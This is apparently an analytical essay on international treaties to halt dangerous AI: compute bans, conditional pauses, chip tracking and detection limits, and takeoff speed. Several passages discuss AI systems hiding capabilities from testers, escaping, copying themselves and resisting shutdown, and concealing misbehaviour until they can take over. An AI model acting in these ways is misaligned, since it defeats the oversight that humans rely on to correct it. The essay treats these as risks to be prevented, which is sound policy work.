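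### Would the ban be sufficient?

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They add that the political will to implement it does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

They wrote that in November 2025, and one of their assumptions has since become less plausible. The treaty restricts the training of new models but lets people keep using old ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if models could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify.

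By August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had cited an experiment in which Anthropic's models clearly outperformed humans at speeding up AI training in the same amount of time. It also noted that independent tests had not yet shown any recent acceleration in overall AI progress, so the danger may still be some way off. But a treaty signed now with the 2025 text would allow thousands of monitored chips to run models that can do some of the research it forbids. It would also need a rule about what people may ask an AI to do.

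Because political will is lacking, the paper sketches a series of smaller steps. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They could then tell each other about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This approach would suit gradual development, but chips would keep spreading and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so the final treaty would have to control more than the one now proposed.

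### A pause that depends on test results

Barten had helped design a less drastic treaty a few months before his exchange with Byrnes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could keep building larger models until a safety institute found an unacceptable risk. Safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test AI models.

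Under the treaty, the institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, for which the proposal gives no number. They would test each model above the threshold several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. Separate auditors would check whether the developer had good security and took safety seriously. Cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers used, so that nobody could train a large model unnoticed. If an institute determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member governments would have to make sure its development stopped.

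Under the proposal, the institutes decide when to pause and governments carry out the decision. The proposal is less clear about what happens when an institute is unsure. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer must wait until they are. But it requires a pause only if they "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. If testers find nothing alarming in a half-trained model but suspect that their tests are too weak, they won't be convinced that the model is safe, but they won't have determined that it is dangerous either. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would surely argue that it may continue training.

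This matters because the tests are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score, and testers cannot anticipate every way an AI might do harm. If the tests miss the danger, the treaty has no other rule that would stop the project. The security audit might still prevent theft, but it would not prevent the model from escaping.

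The treaty could shift the burden of proof to the developer. The proposal would let institutes demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. If every developer had to make a convincing safety case before continuing, a test too weak to show that the risks were low enough would delay the project instead of clearing it. However, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a very capable model, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban for now.

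It is also unclear who would test whom. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, because companies and their governments will not want foreigners to see the details. Other countries would then have to accept its results. The American institute would decide whether American companies had to stop, while working for a government that might fear losing a race with China. In early 2025, when the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring both an American and a Chinese signature on every sizeable run, but this gives each country a way to obstruct the other's research.

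Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their ban stops many harmless runs. The conditional treaty stops very little until something looks wrong, so governments that doubt the danger would find it much easier to sign. It could work well if development is gradual and the first dangerous systems are clumsy enough to fail their tests, but it would give little protection against a system that became dangerous between two tests or could hide its abilities from the testers. Like the ban, it would miss AI trained with little compute unless the institutes added criteria other than compute.

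### Preparing powers without using them

Winter and Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, think it is too early for either kind of restriction. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they regard a treaty banning the most advanced AI as bad policy with no realistic chance of adoption soon. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting where technology will go, and that bad rules are hard to remove. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information takes years, so governments have to start this work before the danger is obvious.

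They therefore want governments to avoid burdensome rules for now while spending an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready. Companies would report confidentially on their most advanced models, and the law would protect employees who warn officials of danger. Governments would pay enough to attract good researchers, test models themselves, and help companies guard their secrets against foreign spies.

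Winter and Bullock also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a legislature could pass a law today that requires a licence for large training runs once government testers confirm that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown. Politicians who think this will never happen would give up little by voting for the law. If it did happen, the government could act at once instead of starting a debate.

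They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which officials would need to halt a dangerous project quickly but could also use to punish critics or entrench themselves. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime.

This is a reasonable fear, but the reforms would leave officials without a clear legal power to stop training when they most needed it. In the case of the Californian company whose half-trained model might be able to take over, the reforms would only make officials more likely to hear about the test result and understand it. Winter and Bullock expect legislators to add substantive rules if dire risks begin to appear. That could work if the warning comes a year or two before the danger, but would probably fail if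 it comes a month before.

A related idea, "pacing" automated AI development, became popular in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. They feared that automated development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, could pose serious risks. They did not say in the letter what pacing would involve.

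The Institute for Progress proposed a definition the following month. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, would draw up thresholds beyond which automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips out of the riskiest research. The company could use them for safety work, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or putting existing AI to wider use.

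The proposal is right to focus on automated research, which happens inside companies, where existing laws are weakest. But it leaves most of the policy to be worked out later. It contains no numerical thresholds, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider shifting resources. The institute does not think that pacing is justified yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by the same team (Fist, Khan and colleagues), says it is not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. AI might also improve much faster under a paced regime than it does now. Pacing could give researchers more time to make takeover-level AI safe, but it is not designed to prevent anyone from building it.

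Its most useful part may be the work on verification. The institute wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose owner can prove what the chips are doing without revealing any secrets, and to hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such technology. Without it, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it". The same tools would help with any of the stricter treaties.

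### Can anyone define what is forbidden?

A common objection to all these treaties is that governments cannot ban something they cannot define. There is no agreed test for superintelligence or for the ability to take over. Even people who agree on using a compute threshold disagree about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulating at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

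Laws often get around this by forbidding something measurable instead of the thing people fear. Drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol, although drivers differ in how much they can drink before they become dangerous. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, although weapons just above that limit were not thought to be different in kind from those just below it. A FLOP limit works the same way. The ten-thousandfold range mostly reflects disagreement about how cautious to be, which diplomats can settle by bargaining.

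Countries need not settle the technical thresholds before negotiating an AI treaty. They often negotiate treaties before working out the technical terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the details of nuclear inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed its members to stabilising greenhouse gases but left binding cuts to later negotiations. An AI treaty could begin with a shared commitment not to build superintelligence until it is safe, and let a technical body set the thresholds later.

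This answers the claim that talks cannot begin, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. In 1946 both the United States and the Soviet Union proposed to ban nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first, and the arms race went ahead. The countries that negotiated the recent pandemic agreement had no clear common aim, and the agreement leaves each in charge of its own health policy. A shared goal is necessary, but the details can still prevent a treaty or make it ineffective.

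Any numerical threshold in the treaty will also go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock recommend letting a regulator update such definitions, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives this job to its technical body. But any lasting change would need both American and Chinese consent, so either country could block an update if it was benefiting from the outdated threshold.

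The objection is strongest against the ban on research, because ideas can't be measured in FLOP. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train models of protein shapes is doing permitted work on a particular application. If the same method turns out to work for general-purpose AI, it may become banned research after many researchers have already read about it. Under the draft treaty, officials would have to decide such cases one by one. There is a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. But few people need to know how to build a bomb, while universities all over the world teach students how to train an AI. If Byrnes is right that takeover-level AI would need little compute, the treaty would have to rely mostly on the research ban, its vaguest rule.

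## How small an AI project could enforcement still reach?

A compute limit works only against projects that inspectors can find. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten published *How to Catch a GPU*, the research on policy levers that Barten had promised Byrnes. They looked for the "enforcement breaking point" of each proposed measure, the project size below which the measure stops working.

They went through eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided the work of enforcement into three tasks:

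- Preventing escape. Chips that are already under supervision must not do anything forbidden.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition. Every newly made chip must go to a supervised site.
- Detecting hidden capacity. Inspectors must find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

The first two tasks take more work as dangerous projects shrink, because inspectors have more owners to deal with, but they don't suddenly become impossible. Whether a supervised building holds ten chips or ten thousand, inspectors can switch off any chip whose activity they can't identify, or cut power to the whole building if they distrust it.

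New chips have to pass through a few factories. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) that make the fast memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. This control would weaken if dangerous AI came to need only simpler chips, because somebody might then build a secret factory. But the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the small data centres it supplied, so governments would lose the ability to detect those data centres before they lost control of chip production.

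### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of the world's advanced AI chips from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only about three million, or 15% of the total. Governments could locate more, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for very large sites.

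Tracing the owners of most AI hardware is fairly easy because a few companies own most of it, and a government can ask them where their chips are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The 4.5 million chips without a traced owner are harder to find. About 1.1 million of those are in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further investigation would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

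Inspectors would then have to look for the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but one would expect smaller sites to be harder to spot because their cooling equipment can look ordinary.

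Electricity records have the same problem. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites. But 100 H100-equivalents need only 0.1 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than that, as do a great many ordinary businesses, such as cold stores and hotels, and inspectors could not visit them all.

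Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that enforcement could reach projects as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided the owner isn't trying to hide. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to keep secret. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find smaller sites than satellites can. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research, so the true figure could be lower.

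*Is a pause enforceable* says in its summary that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This claim is about technology. The paper does not cover legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what anyone would do after discovering a violation. It also leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors.

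The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites would be little help with clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would depend mostly on honest declarations, sales records and informants.

If governments track new chips successfully, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Chips that escaped the search would age and break, and their owners couldn't replace them. But each year of delay makes the search harder. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If inspectors missed 5% of the world's chips today, they would miss about a million. A year later, the same 5% would hold roughly two and a half times as much computing power.

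Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to begin tracking chips before anyone agrees on a treaty. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that new AI chips should have to confirm their location to work, and that small customers should rent computing time over the internet instead of buying chips. Both measures would keep the hardware where a later government could find it, though neither would stop anyone from training a model today. Barnett also warns that nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, so governments might learn only afterward that they had waited too long.

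### How long would 10,000 chips remain too few?

A hidden site just below the breaking point could still do a lot of training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. Over 100 days, 10,000 of them would perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Let C be the number of FLOP that the smallest dangerous training run needs today, and let g be the factor by which better methods cut that number each year. After t years the run needs C/gᵗ, so it comes within reach of the hidden site after

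t = ln(C / (3.5 × 10²⁵)) / ln(g) years.

If C is 10²⁷, this gives about three years when g is 3 and about a year and a half when g is 10. These inputs are only illustrative. 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026. Nobody knows how much compute takeover-level AI would need, or whether today's methods could produce it with any amount of compute.

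The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If inspectors learned to find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, governments would gain about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. If violators could hide a site of 100,000, governments would lose the same amount of time and have about a year left at g = 3 and less than six months at g = 10. A violator who trained at a hidden site for a whole year instead of 100 days would also cut the three years at g = 3 to just under two.

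Reducing g, the yearly improvement in training methods, helps most. If governments could slow it to a factor of 1.3 a year, the wait would be almost 13 years.

The calculation also assumes that all the chips are in one place. Researchers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites connected by the internet, and a project built that way might not need a building recognisable in satellite images. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks skilled violators might evade the traffic monitoring.

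Inspectors who missed a training run would have little chance to correct the mistake. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Finding a hidden training site a month after the run ended might therefore be too late.

### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Researchers estimate g by comparing how much compute developers used in different years to reach the same level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six for this annual factor.

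Studies of newer models tend to find faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. It forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200. A commenter on the forum version objected that a few models drove the result, because Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods, which made almost any later model look efficient.

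*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made another estimate by identifying models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median gain was about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. After reviewing all this work, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The author acknowledged that this best guess was subjective and might change from day to day.

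The high estimates may not apply to the first takeover-level AI. Much of the measured progress probably comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. An early example of learning from a stronger model was DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. This method reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but a secret project would have no takeover-level system to learn from if governments prevented anyone from building one. The high estimates would become much more relevant once such a system existed and its outputs were available.

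Progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past efficiency gains to a few inventions that help large runs far more than small ones. The transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, but for a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only about twentyfold.

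This matters for a treaty that caps the size of training runs. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the same research to the years from 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold. If compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved only 155-fold, and the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of seven. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would last longer than the treaty's drafters assumed and that restrictions on research would be less necessary.

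That encouraging conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could do more than ten million times as much. At that size, an invention that works better in large runs would help the violator a great deal. Researchers who could no longer train large models would also change what they worked on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting compute limit they might find increasingly effective ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

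With C at 10²⁷ and a breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the estimates give these waiting times:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the hidden site is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, compute held fixed | 1.9× | 5.3 |
| Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 3.4 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 4.9 to 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1.5 (4.9 to 0.9) |
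| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 1.1 (4.9 to 0.6) |

Detection would therefore give governments a few years at most, unless they also slow down research or the dangerous run is much larger than 10²⁷ FLOP. AI that can do AI research would raise g by an unknown amount. Epoch AI expects limited compute to slow even automated researchers, but not enough to rule out a sudden acceleration.

### AI that needs almost no compute

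All these figures come from language models and similar systems. They would not apply to the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which he thinks developers could train on about one gaming card. Barnett agrees that controlling AI through hardware would probably not be feasible if a single consumer card were enough.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain uses a general learning method, because people can found companies, invent farming and fly to the moon although evolution did not prepare them for any of it. He thinks most of this method sits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times and learns nearly all of its content. He expects the method to be reasonably simple, because the instructions for growing a brain fit into a fairly small genome and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Neuroscientists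 don't yet understand the method, but in his argument, once somebody does, programmers can write it as code and run it.

This is a decent argument that a better, undiscovered learning method exists, but it doesn't establish how much compute the method needs. For that, Byrnes relies on his views, defended elsewhere, about which computations the brain performs. One commenter on the post estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 95 years to do that many. Byrnes must therefore believe either that the brain's useful computation is much less than this estimate, or that a machine could learn with far less computation than a person uses.

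For enforcement, though, it hardly matters who is right. A hundred H100s could perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, and they would fit in a shipping container that inspectors couldn't tell from any other. A second commenter thought a brain-like system would need thousands of graphics chips because the brain has so many connections between its cells. The commenter's figure of 5,000 came from a chatbot's unchecked calculation, but even that is only half the number of chips below which enforcement breaks down.

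Byrnes expects the inventors to have something like ten H100s, not a single gaming card, and to finish training in a couple of weeks. That comes to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the cluster and the training run would fall below the compute limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so only the treaty's ban on research could apply.

He also expects very little work to separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 30 person-years or less.

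### Would a large project get there first?

In the most detailed reply in the comments, one commenter accepts that a new method might replace language models, but argues that the first working version would be crude and that its developers would make up for that with more hardware. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

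If so, hardware limits would still matter. The commenter raises the possibility that the first version would need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime. That would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 90,000 H100s running for 100 days. A project that large would be hard to hide, and a treaty could stop it. Inventors would then have to find the efficient version without first building the inefficient one. But if governments allowed the large project, its AI researchers might find the efficient one very quickly.

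Byrnes answers that a half-finished copy of the brain's method would be no better than a language model, so nobody would have a reason to spend billions on it. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In his account, reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more. The commenter disagrees, pointing out that earlier Go programs spent years within the human range, and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

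Another reply is that progress would probably be gradual because of how the brain evolved. Evolution improves animals in small steps, and each step usually has to be useful by itself, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate improvements that researchers could find one at a time. A third commenter pointed out that engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which people invented its parts. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in. Byrnes adds that an early improvement could help an animal survive without making an AI look impressive next to a chatbot.

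Finding the method may also take large experiments, even if using it takes little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the inventions behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s and the other half with eight or more. People who build these models also report that many ideas work in small tests and fail in large ones. Finding out whether an idea really works therefore requires a big cluster, which inspectors have a chance to notice.

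This reply is strong for language models but weaker against Byrnes, because he assumes a method that works on small hardware. Its inventors could test it at full scale on ten chips. They might need many attempts, and ten thousand failures of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each would total 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the hidden site in the earlier calculation could perform in 100 days. But hundreds of university groups could divide those attempts among themselves over several years, and none would need an unusual amount of hardware.

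The commenters also disagreed about timing. One saw neuroscience's long failure to find the brain's method as a reason not to expect it within ten years. Another replied that researchers could only recently afford experiments on the scale of a human lifetime, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Even so, that commenter gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years if progress in language models fizzled out. Others suspect the right comparison is the far larger amount of trial and error in all of evolution. Byrnes says the new kind of AI will probably take 5 to 25 years, but that nobody really knows.

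The replies make it fairly likely that large projects would reach dangerous AI before small ones, and that governments could therefore detect the first project to do so. But this isn't safe to assume, because nobody has shown that a method as cheap as the one Byrnes describes is impossible.

### What could governments still control?

If the hardware is too small to find, governments can target only researchers, the papers and code they publish, the money they spend, and the chips that ordinary customers buy.

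Researchers are easier to count than chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI, and he lists 28 ways to check whether they are obeying a research ban. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, work full-time inside the leading laboratories, review papers before publication, and use AI to search a company's code for forbidden methods. The list also includes sting operations, lie detectors and software that monitors employees' computers. Some of these methods aren't ready for use, and Scher thinks some might prove undesirable.

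He guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. If it also held for brain-like AI, and if progress were proportional to effort, a discovery due in 5 to 25 years would take 50 to 250 years with 10% of the effort, and even a much smaller delay would be valuable.

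Two things could undermine this. First, the researchers who worry Byrnes mostly work outside the leading AI companies. They test ideas on toy models and publish the results, and many sincerely describe their work as making AI safer or easier to understand. Byrnes expects them to convince regulators of this too. To cover everyone who might stumble on the method, inspectors would have to look beyond the tens of thousands of specialists. Scher's widest count, which includes all software engineers, is in the tens of millions. Second, AI systems may soon do much of the research. Inspectors can't interview a program that someone has copied onto a home computer, though monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

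Restricting publication would stop one group's discovery from spreading to everyone, but Byrnes doubts that governments would ever treat papers about toy models like nuclear secrets. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. He thinks secrecy could let a careful group that was far ahead test its system slowly, though realistically this would gain months rather than years. But it would keep outside researchers from studying the danger or working on alignment for that kind of AI.

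Restricting funding would help only at an early stage. Governments pay for much of the basic research on brains and learning, and they could stop funding the most worrying projects without searching anyone's office. Investors would also avoid the field if funding it could send them to prison. Fewer people would then look for the method. Once the method was known, restricting funding would do little, because ten H100s cost a few hundred thousand dollars and plenty of people can afford that.

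Consumer chips are harder to control because millions of people already own them, but governments could still require manufacturers to change new ones. Some proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would limit how fast AI chips calculate or exchange data, or would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept renewing a licence. In principle, manufacturers could build the same limits into gaming cards, and nobody would have to inspect people's homes. But limits on exchanging data wouldn't matter if a project needed only one card, and a card slow enough to be safe might be useless for games. Existing cards would also keep working for years without these limits.

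A project using ten H100s, the number Byrnes actually expects, would be easier to police. Governments could forbid private ownership of AI chips and allow their use only in supervised data centres. That would take the remaining chips from honest owners but leave the hidden ones. If a million were hidden, they would be enough for 100,000 clusters of ten.

### Could this work without mass surveillance?

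Barten says governments could probably regulate even a cheap superintelligence without mass surveillance. Whether he is right depends largely on whether anyone has already found out how to build one.

Before the discovery, governments could concentrate on the people and laboratories most likely to make it. They could cut funding, review papers, protect whistleblowers and send inspectors to a few hundred institutions. Researchers would find this intrusive, and critics fear that such powers would become permanent, but most citizens would never meet an inspector. Barten's hope is plausible at this stage, but it requires officials to recognise the dangerous line of research while it still produces only toy models. Byrnes thinks regulating that work is "a hell of an ask", so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Barten would presumably reply that a frightened public could make such regulation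 more likely.

After the discovery, whether enforcement can work depends on who knows the method. If only a few people do, a government might be able to guard it as it guards weapon designs. Once the method is public, even very strong deterrence could fail. If 20,000 groups were able to build the system and harsh penalties deterred 99.9% of them, twenty would remain, and one might be enough for a takeover. To find those twenty within a few weeks, officials would need to know what is running on millions of privately owned computers, which is mass surveillance. Even that might not work, since some of the twenty could be in countries that refuse to take part.

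So Barten's optimism about cheap superintelligence is reasonable only if governments restrict the research before anyone knows it works. If Byrnes's forecast is right, the research will still look irrelevant to almost everybody two years before superintelligence arrives, and perhaps until the week it arrives.

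## Would gradual development give governments enough warning?

Barten's argument depends on gradual development giving governments a warning they can use. But people use "gradual" to mean several things, and only some kinds of gradual development would give that warning.

Progress is continuous if each AI system is only a little better than the one before. It is slow if years pass between the first worrying system and takeover-level AI. The dangers are visible if people outside the laboratory can recognise them while AI systems are still too weak to take over.

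Governments need enough time to act and a danger they can see, and continuous progress guarantees neither. Progress can be continuous but too fast for governments to respond. Slow, continuous progress could also stay hidden if a company kept its best systems to itself or the systems concealed what they could do. A sudden jump, on the other hand, could leave plenty of time if it produced an alarming but fairly weak system and the next advance took ten years.

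### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's objections

Researchers call the transition from modestly useful AI to superintelligence the takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1* quotes a definition of slow takeoff from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used way of training AI on human feedback. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At the 3% or so typical of recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest boom in history, and governments could not fail to notice it.

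Christiano expected gradual development because somebody should be able to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that transforms the world, and the slightly worse one would already be worth a lot of money.

In a 2021 response to the essay, Yudkowsky rejected that step. He granted that every invention has precursors but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology has less than 10% of the effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, physicists had a pile of uranium that could almost sustain one, and that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but have made no progress toward reaching the moon.

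He also argued that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave, because its operators would catch it misbehaving, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. The two might be developed hours apart and look the same from outside until the second one acts.

Yudkowsky thought economic output was a poor warning sign, and he expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI killed everyone. Regulation and habit slow the spread of new products, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months.

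Events since then have partly supported each of them. Language models have earned money at every level of ability, as one would expect from Christiano's reasoning. But AI can now solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics while world output grows far more slowly than 19% a year, so anyone relying on economic growth for a warning would not have received one yet.

Christiano no longer seems to be counting on four years. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If nobody slows down, he also sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that happened, the takeoff would almost certainly fail his own test for being slow. Progress could still be continuous, with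 each system helping to build a slightly better one, but the steps would come too quickly for most governments to respond to each one.

### Thirty person-years or several million

Byrnes expects even less warning. He estimates that a new kind of AI will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

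The two forecasts differ more in how much outsiders would see than in speed. Byrnes notes that the scenario also forecasts a world changed within months, because AI systems would do most of the research. But millions of person-years of work would occupy huge data centres and the world's most closely watched companies, while work by fifteen people would leave almost no trace.

Byrnes's estimate is low mainly because he thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning method, so once developers had it working, they would have little left to invent. He adds that the new AI would not learn by imitation. Language models quickly acquired many human abilities by copying human text, and he thinks they struggle to go far beyond it. An AI that has to work everything out for itself would take much longer to become useful, but he expects further progress after that to take little extra research, as with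 AlphaZero.

Existing language models shorten the warning further. A new AI design will attract little attention or money until it can do things they can't, and they can already do a lot. As they improve, a new design will have to be more capable before anyone outside the field notices it.

He also says that for takeoff to be smooth, something would have to keep the new AI short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, even after it could do remarkable work. He cannot think of anything that would. Developers could run the AI faster, make it larger or set many copies to work together. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look through about 100,000 neuroscience papers on how the brain handles it.

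Byrnes doubts that anyone would release the new AI before it became superintelligent. Its developers would need so little compute that they would not need customers to pay for it, and their engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn it into a product. There might then be no sales, job losses or strange incidents for a government to react to. At the low end of his range, a single training run takes the system from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week.

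If the brain's method is a collection of separate tricks, developers could get stuck at several points. Byrnes considers such a case, in which middling AI systems spread around the world for five years before a far better one arrives, and he thinks the better one could still overpower them all. Even if he is right, five years of middling AI would give a legislature far more warning than two years without it.

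### Do profitable technologies jump like this?

The usual reply, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. Companies look hard for profitable ideas, so most technologies improve in small steps, each arriving soon after it becomes possible.

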